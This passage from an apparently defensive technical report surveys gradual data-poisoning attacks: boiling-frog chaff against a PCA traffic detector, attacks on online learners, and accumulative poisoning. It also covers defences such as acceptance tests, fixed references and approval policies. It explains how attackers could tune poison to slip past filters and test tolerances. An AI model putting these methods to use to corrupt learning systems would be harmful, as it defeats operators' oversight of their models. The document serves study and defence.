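Researchers at Berkeley and Intel tested a slow attack on a detector for large computer networks. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) reports early results, and *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) gives a fuller account. The data came from Abilene, a US backbone network with 12 access points. Traffic could flow from any access point to any other or back to itself, which made 144 possible flows. The detector was meant to catch denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker floods one of these flows with traffic to overwhelm a victim.

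The detector measures the total traffic on each link every five minutes, not the individual flows, and each link carries many flows. It uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which this traffic varies most. On Abilene, four directions capture most of the normal variation. The detector subtracts the part of each new measurement that lies along these four directions, and raises an alarm if the squared length of the remainder is above a threshold. A flood on one flow usually leaves a large remainder.

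To prepare for a flood, the attacker sends junk traffic, called chaff, along the same flow. In the most practical version, the attacker monitors one access point and adds chaff only when traffic there is above average. This raises the peaks and increases the flow's variance. When the operator retrains the detector, the extra variation becomes part of what PCA models as normal, and one of the four directions tilts towards the flow. A later flood leaves a smaller remainder.

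Nelson found that the detector missed 3.67% of floods when trained on clean data, but 28% after a single week of chaff that raised average traffic on the affected links by 10%. Rubinstein and colleagues had earlier reported a similar increase, from 4% to 24%. The miss rate was 38% for an attacker who could see all traffic in the network, including future traffic, and add chaff anywhere. No real attacker could do this, but the result indicates how much better an attacker with more information might do.

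A sudden 10% increase might attract attention, so the researchers also tried a slower method. They called it boiling frog poisoning, after the folk tale that a frog will stay in water that heats up slowly. The operator retrains the detector every week on the previous week's traffic, after removing anything the detector flagged.

1. In the first week, the detector trains on clean traffic.
2. In the second week, the attacker adds a small amount of chaff. The detector flags little of it, and the rest goes into the next training set.
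3. Each week after that, the attacker adds a fixed percentage more. The detector has already adjusted to the previous week's chaff, so it continues to let most of the new chaff through.
4. When the detector has shifted far enough, the attacker stops sending chaff and launches the flood.

Nelson compared weekly increases in chaff of 1%, 2%, 5% and 15%. At 5% and 15%, the share of missed floods rose substantially within a few weeks. The two slower schedules took many weeks to have the same effect but were harder to notice. In the 2008 experiments, increasing the volume by 5% a week for three weeks gave the attacker a 50% chance of evading detection. If volume here means total traffic on the poisoned flow, the flow would have carried about 16% more by the end. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, a short paper on the same work, reports that the slow schedules needed much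 less chaff and only moderately more time.

As with the sphere, the attacker can add less poisoned data at a time by taking longer. The network detector is easier to attack in one respect, because it trains on only one week of traffic. The clean data from before the attack soon drops out of the training set and no longer keeps the detector from shifting.

The researchers did not try an acceptance test, but their way of measuring missed floods could serve as one. They simulated a flood on each of the 144 flows in each of the 2,016 five-minute windows of a test week, about 290,000 floods in all. An operator could run the same simulation on a stored week of clean traffic before deploying each retrained detector.

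As with rare intrusions, the operator would need a separate tolerance for each flow. If chaff raised the miss rate on one flow from 3.67% to 28% and left the others unchanged, the average over all 144 flows would rise by only about 0.17 percentage points, which is within most tolerances. Separate results would also show weaknesses that no attacker caused. For example, two flows between Chicago and Los Angeles aligned so closely with the detector's four directions that floods on them were easy to miss even without chaff. To catch a boiling-frog attack, the operator would also need to compare each new detector with a fixed reference, because the attacker can choose a weekly increase that makes each detector only slightly worse than the last.

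### Making the detector harder to move

In *Antidote* (2009), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues instead changed how the detector learns. Ordinary PCA finds the directions with the greatest variance. Variance depends on squared distances from the mean, so a few extreme measurements can dominate it. Their detector, also called Antidote, replaces variance with the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from the median.

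For example, the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 have a median absolute deviation of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1.6. If an attacker changes the 5 to 100, the median absolute deviation is still 1, but the standard deviation rises to about 44. An attacker has to control half of the data to push the median absolute deviation to any value they like. Antidote searches for the directions in which the data has the largest median absolute deviation. It also sets its alarm threshold using medians, and assumes that large remainders are more common than they would be under a normal distribution.

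Nelson found that in one-week attacks, Antidote missed about half as many floods as the original detector for a given amount of chaff. Antidote performed slightly worse with no chaff, but better with only 5%. At 20%, the original detector was close to random guessing, while Antidote had lost little of its accuracy.

These results may somewhat overstate Antidote's protection, since the researchers designed their strongest attack against ordinary PCA. That attack did the least damage to Antidote, while adding chaff at random, the weakest method against PCA, worked about as well against Antidote as it had against PCA. An attacker who knew that the operator used Antidote would design the chaff differently. Halving the miss rate also does not impose a cap like the one in Kloft and Laskov's analysis, so a patient attacker might still succeed by continuing for longer. The operator could use an acceptance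 test alongside Antidote, because Antidote would make each week's chaff less effective and so give the test more weeks to detect the damage.

### Detectors in industrial plants

Two studies from 2020 examined whether slow poisoning also works on neural networks that monitor industrial plants. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) studied autoencoders, networks that compress a sequence of sensor readings and try to reconstruct it. After training on normal operation, an autoencoder reconstructs normal readings well and unusual ones badly, so a large reconstruction error triggers an alarm. Operators retrain the network periodically.

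The attacker in this study has taken over a sensor and wants, for example, to report a low water level while a tank is full, so that the plant's controller lets the tank overflow. Normally the detector would flag this reading because it does not fit the others. The operator retrains the detector only on data that raised no alarm, so the attacker first sends slightly false readings and moves them towards the final value in steps small enough to avoid one. The attacker knows everything about the detector, including when it is retrained. However, the controller and the detector receive the same false readings, so the attacker cannot mislead one without affecting the other.

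Kravchik and Shabtai also required the poisoned detector to raise no alarms on clean validation data, so a successful attack would pass a test based only on false alarms, such as Kloft and Laskov's. Kravchik and Shabtai tried two methods for generating false readings. Both worked on artificial signals, but only for a limited range of attacks. On SWaT, a widely used dataset from a water-treatment testbed, both methods failed for all ten relevant attacks. They concluded that these detectors seem harder to poison than image or malware classifiers.

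*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (December 2020), however, reports that an attacker can make such a detector accept specific attacks without substantially affecting how it handles normal operation. An attacker who does not know the retraining schedule has to inject the false readings several times. The resistance in the first study may therefore have been due more to the limits of the two attack methods than to the strength of the detector.

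Kloft and Laskov had warned about this problem. They argue that experiments cannot establish security guarantees because a defender must consider the worst possible attack, including attacks nobody has tried. Their bounds cover every attack that satisfies the assumptions, but apply only to one simple detector. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, a Purdue University dissertation, estimates the smallest number of poisoned examples an attacker should expect to need against three more widely used detectors, then compares the estimates with the numbers needed on standard test datasets. Such an estimate is not a guarantee, but it could help an operator decide how often to retrain and how much new data to accept from one source.

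The extra time a slow attack gives the operator helps only if someone notices the attack before it does harm. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) studied this problem in simulated robots whose inputs gradually drifted, with no attacker involved. Below a certain rate of drift, the detectors adapted and never raised an alarm. Under stronger drift, a hopping robot called Hopper could fall over before any detector responded. The detectors needed about 50 steps of data after the drift began, but at one setting the robot fell after an average of 25. An acceptance test avoids this problem when the damage is measurable on the holdout set, because the test runs before the update is deployed.

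## Online gradient learners: damage prepared by harmless-looking updates

The sphere detector in the last section averages its data points, so each poisoned point moves it by a predictable distance. Many other models consist of weights that a training algorithm adjusts after every example, and the size and direction of each adjustment depend on the current weights. An attacker can exploit this by sending updates that barely change the model's accuracy but cause a later update to do more damage. An acceptance test that measures only accuracy may approve all of these preparatory updates.

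### Learning by small steps

The most common way to train such a model on a stream of data is online gradient descent. Let $\theta_t$ be the weights after $t$ examples, and let the loss $\ell$ measure how badly the model does on one example. When an example $x_t$ with label $y_t$ arrives, the new weights are

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla\ell(\theta_t, x_t, y_t).$$

The gradient $\nabla\ell$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the algorithm takes a small step the opposite way. The learning rate $\eta$ controls the length of the step. For logistic regression, a simple classifier that predicts $+1$ or $-1$ from the sign of $\theta^\top x$, the update becomes

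$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\,\frac{y_t x_t}{1 + \exp(y_t\theta_t^\top x_t)}.$$

Each example moves the weights in the direction of $y_t x_t$. If the model already gets the example right with high confidence, the denominator is large and the weights hardly move.

Wang and Chaudhuri found that learners are more vulnerable to semi-online attackers, who care only about the final model, than to fully online attackers, who want to maximise the total loss during learning. Learners whose learning rate falls quickly were also more vulnerable, presumably because later clean examples can do little to correct early damage. The 2019 follow-up, *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, models a more realistic fully online attacker, who knows the stream only up to the present and can insert examples only at positions fixed in advance.

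An operator who tests a copy of the model at intervals faces something like a series of semi-online attacks, because only the model at the end of an interval can reach users. In the follow-up's semi-online experiments, the attacker added all the poison at the end of the stream, where no clean examples follow to undo it. Earlier results had shown that this placement works best. An operator could make this placement harder by ending each interval at an unpredictable time.

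### How fast an attacker can get past a filter

The 2019 study measures the strength of a filter by how many poisoned examples an attacker needs to bring the weights close to a chosen target. In the simplest attack, every example points from the current weights straight towards the target. If the filter only limits the length of $x$, each example removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining distance, so the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the precision the attacker wants. If 10 examples reduce the distance to a tenth, 20 reduce it to a hundredth. Halving an already small length limit roughly doubles the number needed, but also excludes more clean examples.

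Other filters can stop the attack completely. Each example adds a positive multiple of $yx$ to the weights. If every example that the filter allows pushes the weights at least slightly to the left, no number of them can move the weights to the right. The study works out when this happens for four filters:

| Filter | What it lets through | Poisoning is fast if | Poisoning is impossible if |
|---|---|---|---|
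| Length limit | Any example up to a set length | Always | Never |
| Labelling oracle | Examples up to a set length, labelled by someone other than the attacker | Even very short examples that point towards the target get the label the attacker needs | The labels make every allowed example push away from the target |
| Distance to centroid | Examples close to the average of their class | The permitted distance is large enough to include the origin for either class | Both class averages push away from the target, and the permitted distance is too small to change this |
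| Slab | Examples close to their class average along the line joining the two averages | The permitted band includes the origin for either class | Neither band includes the origin, and every allowed example pushes the wrong way along that line |

The origin matters because examples close to it are short, which lets the attacker make precise adjustments. The last two filters also need class averages from clean data that the attacker cannot change, much as an acceptance test needs a clean holdout set.

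Between these extremes, the speed can vary enormously. Suppose a model has a single weight of 0.5, the attacker wants to raise it to 1, and the learning rate is 1. An attacker who can choose any $x$ up to 10 needs only one example, with $x \approx 1.63$. If the filter allows only $x = 10$, the model already classifies the example correctly, so each update barely changes the weight. The study shows that the attacker needs at least 8 examples in this case, and at least 551 if only $x = 20$ is allowed. These minimums assume that every step is as large as the first, but the steps shrink as the weight grows, so the attacker actually needs about 217 and 1.2 million examples, respectively. If only $x = 2.5$ is allowed, the first example raises the weight past the target to about 1.06, and no further example can lower it.

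The researchers tested three of the filters, leaving out the labelling oracle, on tumour data, film reviews, and images of digits and of fashion items. The attacker tried to reverse the classifier by adding 80 to 200 poisoned examples. As predicted, the length limit was the weakest filter. The Slab filter was the strongest and could still block the attack while keeping 70% to 80% of the clean examples.

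An acceptance test would easily catch a reversed classifier, so an attacker facing such a test would choose a target only slightly worse than the deployed model. If the filter is weak, a few examples could be enough to reach that target. The attacker would then have to wait for the next acceptance before choosing a new target, so the test schedule would limit the attack's speed more than the filter would.

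### Easy and hard tasks

A fully online attacker's success also depends on how quickly clean examples repair the damage. The study illustrates this with two artificial tasks. In both, the attacker adds one poisoned example for every ten clean ones, and the only filter is a length limit of 1.

In the easy task, $x$ is either 1 or $-1$ and the label is its sign. Every clean example contains everything the model has to learn, so one is enough to correct the weight after a poisoned example makes it negative. The attacker can cause errors on at most 10% of the clean examples.

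The hard task has 10,000 features, and each clean example contains one of them. The attacker can almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples. One poisoned example can contain all 10,000 features and lower the sum of their weights by up to 100, while ten clean examples together raise it by at most 10.

The experiments showed the same pattern when 10% of the stream was poisoned. Errors were lowest on the tumour data, which has nine features, and highest on the film reviews. With weak filters, the attacker caused more errors on the reviews than there were poisoned examples. Most of the best filter settings kept 70% or 90% of the stream, because stricter ones also slowed learning from clean data.

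### Accumulative poisoning

All these attacks lower accuracy as they go, which a monitor could detect. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that delays nearly all the damage until a single update. In the accumulative phase, the attacker makes the model sensitive to one particular batch of data, the trigger batch, while keeping its accuracy almost unchanged. The model's accuracy collapses when it trains on that batch.

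If $V$ is a set of validation data and $S$ is the trigger batch, one training step on $S$ changes the validation loss $\mathcal{L}$ approximately as follows:

$$\mathcal{L}(V;\theta_{T+1}) \approx \mathcal{L}(V;\theta_T) - \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(V;\theta_T)^\top\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(S;\theta_T).$$

In normal training, the two gradients point in roughly the same direction. Their product is positive, and the loss falls. An ordinary poisoner changes only $S$. Pang and colleagues also change the weights $\theta_T$, through the updates that come before the trigger batch, so that the product becomes as negative as possible. The constraint is

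$$\mathcal{L}(V;\theta_T^{\text{poisoned}}) \leq \mathcal{L}(V;\theta_T^{\text{clean}}) + \gamma,$$

where $\gamma$ is the largest increase in loss that the attacker allows before the trigger. It plays the same role as the tolerance in an acceptance test, so an attacker who knew the tolerance could set $\gamma$ to match.

At each step, the attacker's poisoned update has two parts. One resembles the update clean data would have produced, which keeps accuracy up. The other, weighted by a parameter $\lambda$, makes the product of the gradients more negative. A higher $\lambda$ does more damage in the end but makes the preparation easier to notice.

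The main experiments used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, and a neural network called ResNet-18. The model trained on clean images for 20,000 steps and reached 83.38% accuracy. After 1,000 poisoned steps, less than 5% of its training so far, it was still 82.09% accurate. One step on a clean trigger batch of 100 images then reduced its accuracy to 27.66%.

That result comes from a simulation of federated learning, in which clients train a shared model together and send the operator gradients instead of data. The attacker altered these gradients directly. An attacker who could alter only the images did much less damage, as the other results of Pang and colleagues show:

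| What the attacker altered | Attack | Accuracy before the last batch | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Poisoned batch only | 83.38% | 72.07% |
| Gradients | Accumulative phase, then clean batch | 82.09% | 27.66% |
| Images | Poisoned batch only | 83.38% | 80.52% |
| Images | Accumulative phase, then clean batch | 80.90% | 76.94% |
| Images | Accumulative phase, then poisoned batch | 81.16% | 70.13% |

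In the third and fifth rows, the attacker could change each pixel of the poisoned batch by up to a tenth of its range. The largest drops with altered images were about 12 percentage points, and some of these also required changing a setting of the training algorithm, which someone who only supplies data can't do. When the attacker poisoned just 10% of the images in each batch, the final step still caused a drop of about 6 points. These smaller figures are the better guide to the data poisoning in this report.

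Pang and colleagues tested two types of defence. The first, gradient clipping, shortens any gradient above a set length. Accuracy after the trigger batch was 27.66% with a limit of 10 (the result above), 69.54% with a limit of 1 and 80.98% with a limit of 0.1. The strictest limit therefore prevented most of the damage, but clipping also slows ordinary learning. The second defence was anomaly detection on the altered images. On all four detectors tested, images from the accumulative phase registered as less unusual than those from an ordinary poisoning attack.

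### What an acceptance test would catch

Pang and colleagues assume a monitor that tracks accuracy during training and stops training if accuracy falls sharply. The attack succeeds because accuracy collapses in a single step, before the monitor can intervene. They did not try an acceptance test, so what follows is inferred from their results.

The test would protect users from the collapse by rejecting the model with 27.66% accuracy before deployment, since a loss of 54 points exceeds any reasonable tolerance. However, the preparation might well pass, because it lowered accuracy by only 1.29 points over 1,000 steps. With a tolerance of 1 point and a standard error of 0.4 points, as in the first section's example, the operator would accept a single candidate containing all 1,000 steps about 23% of the time. If the operator tested every 500 steps and each half of the preparation lowered accuracy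 by the same amount, each candidate would pass about 81% of the time.

After rejecting the collapsed candidate, the operator would still have the sensitised model in service. It would answer users' questions normally but could be difficult to train further. If other ordinary batches also made it collapse, the operator would have to keep rejecting candidates, and the model would stop learning. The log would also be misleading, because it would link each failure to a clean batch.

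It is unclear how often ordinary batches would cause a collapse. The attack prepares the model for one particular batch, which the attacker has to supply or know in advance. According to the formula above, ordinary batches cannot all raise the loss, because their average gradient is close to the validation gradient and the product of a gradient with itself is never negative. But the formula holds only for small steps, and if the sensitised model produces very large gradients, a step in the right direction could overshoot and do harm anyway. The model might also recover if training continued after the collapse, but Pang and colleagues measured accuracy only immediately after the trigger batch.

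Some training procedures should make the attack harder. If the operator stores new examples in a buffer and shuffles them, the attacker can no longer decide which ones are grouped together. If the operator trains each candidate from scratch on old and new data, the candidate does not inherit the sensitised weights, although the poisoned examples remain in the training set. A lower learning rate would reduce the damage from the last step, but it would also slow learning.

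### Going back several versions

Rolling back one version from the deployed model may not be enough, because the attacker may have prepared the model over many accepted updates. However, the rejected batch gives the operator a clue, since it is likely to be the trigger.

1. The operator saves the rejected batch and makes copies of the stored earlier models.
2. Each copy trains on that batch for as many steps as the rejected candidate did.
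3. The operator scores each copy on the holdout set before and after this training.
4. The newest version that does not get worse marks the latest point at which the model could still have been clean.

The results of Pang and colleagues suggest that the operator should then go back further. In one series of experiments, accuracy after a clean trigger batch was 84% when the attacker had prepared the model for 50 steps, 78% after 100 steps, 63% after 200 and 42% after 500. A model with 50 steps of preparation would therefore look healthy in this check. As with any rollback, the operator would also need to check the data accepted since the chosen version.

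Old versions of the model can also help find poisoned examples. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*, give each incoming example to both the current model and an earlier one, and measure how much their outputs differ. An attacker who designs poison for the current model doesn't account for how an old one will respond. In experiments with CIFAR-10, the two models' outputs differed more on poisoned examples than on clean ones, and the gap widened when the earlier model was older. The comparison also helped distinguish poisoned images from harmless but unfamiliar ones, in this case photographs of house numbers.

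Zhu and colleagues use this measure to decide which examples to correct before training, rather than discard whole batches. This could save clean data that an acceptance test would reject. An attacker who knew about the comparison could presumably take both models into account when designing examples, though this would constrain the attack further. The older model should predate the attack, because otherwise it may already react to the poison much as the current one does.

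### Testing how a candidate responds to training

An operator could also test how sensitive a candidate is to further training before accepting it, by training several disposable copies for one step, each on a different batch of trusted data, and scoring them on the holdout set. A healthy model's score should change little. In experiments by Pang and colleagues, training on one clean batch raised the unpoisoned model's accuracy from 83.38% to 84.07%.

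With 20 copies, this check requires 20 training steps and 20 rounds of scoring. If one in ten ordinary batches would make the candidate collapse, there is about a 12% chance that none of the 20 will. If only one in a hundred would, that chance rises to about 82%. The check is therefore better at finding models that will cause repeated rejections than at finding a trigger that only the attacker has. An attacker who knew about the check could also try to make the model respond normally to typical batches. No published experiment seems to have tested the check, which would be fairly simple to add to the work of Pang and colleagues.

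### Guarantees against attackers who adapt

Like Kloft and Laskov's bounds, the certificates in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* are proven upper limits on the damage any attacker can do under certain assumptions. At each step, the learner receives a poisoned example with a fixed probability $\epsilon$, and otherwise a clean example from a distribution that never changes. The attacker sees everything the learner has done so far and can choose any example from an allowed set, such as examples up to a certain length. The attacker wants to maximise a loss $\ell_{\text{adv}}$, averaged over an unlimited number of steps.

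The bound uses a function $\lambda$ that gives every possible set of weights a score (it is unrelated to the $\lambda$ of the accumulative attack). If $\theta'$ are the weights that follow $\theta$, the long-run average loss is at most

$$\max_{\theta,\,z}\;\Big(\ell_{\text{adv}}(\theta) + \mathbb{E}[\lambda(\theta')] - \lambda(\theta)\Big),$$

where $z$ is the attacker's example. In a long run, the changes in score from one step to the next add up to the difference between the last score and the first. As long as the scores stay bounded, this difference becomes negligible when spread over many steps. The average loss therefore cannot exceed the largest value that the whole expression can take in one step. Any suitable $\lambda$ gives a valid bound, and the difficulty is finding one that gives a low bound.

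For example, suppose the learner is estimating an average whose true value is 0. It updates its estimate to $\theta' = (1-\eta)\theta + \eta z$, and the attacker wants to push the estimate up but cannot submit a value above $r$. With $\lambda(\theta) = \theta/\eta$, the expression in brackets simplifies to $\epsilon z$, so the long-run average error is at most $\epsilon r$. An attacker who supplies 5% of the data and can submit values up to 2 cannot raise the estimate by more than 0.1 on average. This bound is the best possible because an attacker who always submits $r$ reaches it.

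The theorem covers any learning rule, but the researchers could compute bounds efficiently only for estimating averages and for linear classifiers. They also used the bounds to choose the learning rate and the strength of regularisation (which keeps the weights small), by minimising a combination of the loss on clean data and the certified worst case. For example, they tuned a classifier on pairs of handwritten digits such as 4 and 9, then tested it on 1 and 7.

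They tested the certificates on three image datasets, with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned. Three kinds of attack consistently did less damage than the certified limit, as they should if the proofs are correct. The damage from the best possible attack lies between that of the strongest attack tested and the certified limit. They also applied the method to a simple model that predicts how helpful or correct people will find a chatbot's answers, since users who give such feedback could poison it. Some settings made this model much more vulnerable than others.

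These certificates would offer little protection against accumulative poisoning, even if someone could compute them for large neural networks. They limit average loss, which a brief collapse hardly affects. If a model fell from 82% to 28% accuracy for one step in every thousand, its average accuracy would drop by only about 0.05 percentage points. An acceptance test addresses this problem because it can keep the bad version out of service, but the published bounds apply to learners without such a test.

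### Checking each task against the one before

In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan (2026) study models that learn from a sequence of datasets, called tasks, without keeping the old ones. For each task, the learner minimises the loss on the new data plus a penalty for moving away from the previous weights. They mainly ask whether the model still approaches the best possible weights as the number of tasks grows when an attacker has poisoned some of them.

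They show that no guarantee is possible in general for learners of this kind if the attacker can poison a fixed share of all tasks and shift the data in a consistent direction. Their proof uses a model with one weight and an attacker who adds the same amount $\Delta$ to the labels in every task. A learner that keeps giving weight to new tasks ends up wrong by $\Delta$, while one that stops never corrects its initial error. The learner cannot distinguish the attack from a genuine change in the data. An operator with a trusted holdout set has information that this learner lacks, so the result does not show that an acceptance test would fail.

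Hu and Duan propose task-to-task verification for cases where the attacker can poison only a limited number of tasks. Checking how far each task moves the weights is not enough, because a large movement could come from a poisoned task pushing a good model away or a clean task pulling a poisoned model back. An operator who rejected the collapsed candidate in an accumulative attack would face a similar problem.

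1. The learner trains on a new task and records how the weights changed.
2. It combines this change with the previous one in a way that cancels out the effect of all earlier tasks. The result is a score that depends mainly on the last two tasks.
3. If the score is far above its recent average, the learner discards both updates and returns to the weights from two tasks ago.
4. Otherwise, it keeps the new weights and continues.

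Discarding both updates avoids having to decide which task was poisoned, but it often throws out a clean update. The method also has to store about $3p^2$ numbers for a model with $p$ weights, or three trillion for a million weights, although an approximation reduces this to a multiple of $p$.

Hu and Duan prove a guarantee for linear regression in which all tasks share the same true weights, every task is sufficiently informative, and the attacker changes only labels. Here the learner uses a threshold derived from the theory in place of the recent average. If the attacker poisons $K$ of $T$ tasks, the expected squared error of the weights is at most on the order of

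$$\frac{K^2}{T}.$$

Any attack that stays below the threshold gets through, but its influence fades as the model learns from more tasks. Each undetected attack can shift the final weights by on the order of $1/\sqrt{T}$. Together, $K$ attacks can shift them by $K/\sqrt{T}$, and squaring this gives the bound. If the attacker poisons twice as many tasks, the learner needs four times as many tasks in total for the same guarantee. The main theorem assumes that $K$ stays fixed however long learning continues, though Hu and Duan say that $K$ can grow, as long as it grows more slowly than $T$, if the noise in the data is well behaved.

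They also tested the method on image classifiers, splitting each of two datasets into 100 tasks and poisoning 10 at random. The method detected every attack. On CIFAR-100, they trained only the last layer of a large pretrained network. Accuracy stayed deceptively stable under attack, while the method's scores showed clear peaks. An acceptance test based on accuracy might therefore have approved some of the poisoned updates. On CIFAR-10, where they trained a smaller network from scratch, accuracy was less stable.

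These attacks were infrequent and produced clear peaks in the score, so the experiments did not test how the method handles an attacker trying to avoid detection. The version tested compares each score with a recent average, which an attacker could perhaps raise gradually, as in boiling-frog poisoning. Accumulative poisoning could be even harder to defend against. If the score rose only when the trigger batch arrived, the learner would discard that update and the one before it, but keep the earlier updates that had made the model sensitive to the trigger.

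## Medical software: small accepted losses that add up

A series of updates can ruin a model even if each one passes an acceptance test. This can happen when the operator compares each candidate only with the deployed model, because every accepted loss lowers the standard for the next update. Medical statisticians already knew this problem from drug trials and call it bio-creep. Some trials only have to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. If the existing drug qualified in the same way, a chain of such trials can end with a drug much worse than the first.

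Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied whether small accepted losses could add up in medical software that learns from new patient data. At the time, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved only "locked" algorithms, which do not change after approval. It had proposed letting manufacturers deploy updates without a new review if they followed a procedure agreed in advance, but had not specified the procedure. Feng and colleagues compared six possible policies.

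Their study involves no attacker, but they let the manufacturer propose any update, including a harmful one, and choose each proposal after seeing the earlier decisions. A gradual poisoner has much the same freedom. Honest manufacturers can also make a product worse, for example by using fewer measurements to cut costs. Some may have a commercial reason to make changes that do not help patients, because competitors find it hard to compare their products with one that keeps changing.

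### How two acceptable updates can make a worse model

Feng and colleagues judge diagnostic software by its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it flags) and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). They consider an update acceptable if neither measure falls by more than a set margin and at least one improves. This margin is the acceptance test's tolerance, and it applies to each measure separately.

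One of their examples is ContaCT, which looks for blocked blood vessels in brain scans and had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 89%. Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points. An update to 83% sensitivity and 90% specificity is acceptable, because sensitivity falls by only 4 points and specificity rises. A second update, to 84% sensitivity and 86% specificity, is then also acceptable. But it is 3 points worse than the original on both measures, and would have failed a direct comparison with the original because neither measure improved.

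### How long the test delays an attacker

The same arithmetic gives the delay that an acceptance test imposes on gradual poisoning. Suppose the operator accepts a candidate if its holdout score is at most $t$ below that of the deployed model. If $s_0$ is the score at the start and $s_k$ the score after $k$ accepted updates, each update has lowered the score by at most $t$, so

$$s_0 - s_k \leq kt.$$

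An attacker who wants a measured loss of $L$ therefore needs at least

$$k \geq \frac{L}{t}$$

accepted updates, rounded up to a whole number. With a tolerance of 0.5 percentage points, a loss of 10 points takes at least 20 updates. This is 20 days if the operator updates the model daily, but only 20 hours if the updates are hourly.

The calculation ignores sampling error. Suppose the operator tests every candidate on a fresh holdout set, and the measured loss has a standard error of 0.4 points, as in the earlier example with 2,000 holdout examples. An update with a true loss of 0.5 points then passes about half the time, so an attacker who needs 20 of them has to make about 40 attempts on average. An update with a true loss of 1 point passes about one time in ten. The attacker needs only 10 of these, which is below the formula's minimum, but getting them through takes about 95 attempts on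 average. The larger steps are slower than the smaller ones and leave about 85 rejections in the operator's log.

The delay applies only to harm that the holdout set measures. An attacker who installs a backdoor without lowering the score may need just one update.

Even for measurable harm, the formula limits only the net loss. If the clean data in a batch would have raised the score by 0.3 points, the attacker can do 0.8 points of damage and still pass with a tolerance of 0.5. The operator sees a slight decline, or none if the attacker does less damage, while the model falls further behind where it would be with clean data alone. An operator could estimate this hidden loss by training a second model only on data from trusted sources and comparing the two.

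### Which model to compare with

If an attacker made each of the 20 updates lower the score by exactly the tolerance, the test would accept them all, and an operator who read only the decisions in the log would see nothing wrong. The decline becomes obvious when the operator compares the latest score with the first. An acceptance test can make this comparison for every update by using a fixed reference, which is an earlier trusted model or score that stays the same as later updates are accepted.

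Let $F$ be the largest loss the operator allows relative to a reference score $s_0$. If the test accepts only candidates that score at least $s_0 - F$, no accepted model can have lost more than $F$, however many updates came before it. Kloft and Laskov's limit on the total false-alarm rate works in the same way. The operator can also apply both limits, accepting a candidate only if its score $s_c$ satisfies

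$$s_c \geq \max(s_d - t,\; s_0 - F),$$

where $s_d$ is the score of the deployed model.

The table shows the lowest score an attacker can reach if the model starts at 90%, the tolerance against the deployed model is 0.5 points, and the limit against the fixed reference is 2 points. The table again ignores sampling error.

| Accepted updates | Compared with deployed model | Compared with fixed reference | Compared with both |
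|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.5% | 88% | 89.5% |
| 4 | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| 20 | 80% | 88% | 88% |

The fixed reference caps the total loss but lets the attacker cause all of it in a single update. Using both keeps the cap and spreads the loss over at least four updates.

A fixed reference gives less protection once the model has improved. Suppose the reference scored 80% and learning from clean data has since raised the deployed model to 90%. With a limit of 2 points, a test against the fixed reference alone would accept a candidate that scores 78%, a sudden fall of 12 points. If the operator also compares candidates with the deployed model, the same fall is still possible but takes at least 24 updates.

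The operator can avoid this by raising the reference after an improvement, ideally once someone has checked the new model independently. Automatically moving the reference to the latest accepted model is riskier. If the operator did this every month, the cap would apply only within each month, and the attacker could cause a loss of 2 points a month indefinitely. That is still much less than the 15 points that could be lost over 30 daily updates if the operator compared each update only with the deployed model.

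### Six approval policies

Two of the policies that Feng and colleagues studied use these simple comparisons. Reset compares a candidate update with the deployed model, and Baseline compares it with the initial model. In both, the candidate has to pass a statistical test with a 5% error level, so the manufacturer has to provide evidence that the update is acceptable. They also studied two extremes, Blind, which accepts every update, and Fixed, which keeps the initial model forever.

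The remaining two policies limit the number of errors over many decisions. The BAC ("bad approval count") policy compares each candidate with every model accepted so far. If the tests made no errors, neither sensitivity nor specificity could fall more than the margin below the best value that any accepted model had reached. This works like a fixed reference, except that the reference rises with each improvement.

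Because the tests make errors, BAC also has an error budget. A bad approval occurs when the policy accepts a model that is not an acceptable replacement for at least one model accepted earlier.

1. The manufacturer proposes a new model, and the policy gives it a share $\alpha_t$ of the error budget.
2. The policy compares the candidate with the accepted models in order, starting with the oldest. It stops at the first comparison that the candidate fails.
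3. If the candidate does not pass at first, the policy can test it again as new patient data arrives, up to a deadline. The share $\alpha_t$ covers all these attempts.
4. The policy limits new shares so that all the shares in a moving window of time never add up to more than the budget $\alpha$.

A bad candidate can be approved only if it wrongly passes the first comparison it should fail, which happens with probability at most $\alpha_t$. Adding up these probabilities shows that the expected number of bad approvals in any window is at most $\alpha$. Feng and colleagues used a budget of 0.2 and a window of 15 time points. If 15 candidates shared this budget equally, each would be tested at an error level of about 1.3%, much stricter than the 5% used by Reset.

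The guarantee applies only within each window, because the budget renews as old tests leave the window. Over ten windows, it allows up to two bad approvals on average. An unlimited window would make the guarantee permanent, but the policy would gradually use up its budget and stop accepting anything. A bad approval does less lasting harm under BAC than under Reset, because later candidates still have to match the better models that came before it.

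The sixth policy, BABR ("bad approval and benchmark ratios"), increases the budget when the software improves. A model becomes a new benchmark if it is demonstrably better than the previous one. With $b$ new benchmarks in the window, the policy can spend up to $\alpha(1+b)$, so two new benchmarks raise a budget from 0.2 to 0.6. Feng and colleagues count benchmarks rather than approvals because a manufacturer could inflate its approvals by switching back and forth between two similar models. The extra budget seems harder to justify against a poisoner, who could wait for honest data to improve the model and then exploit the more lenient tests.

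### What the simulations found

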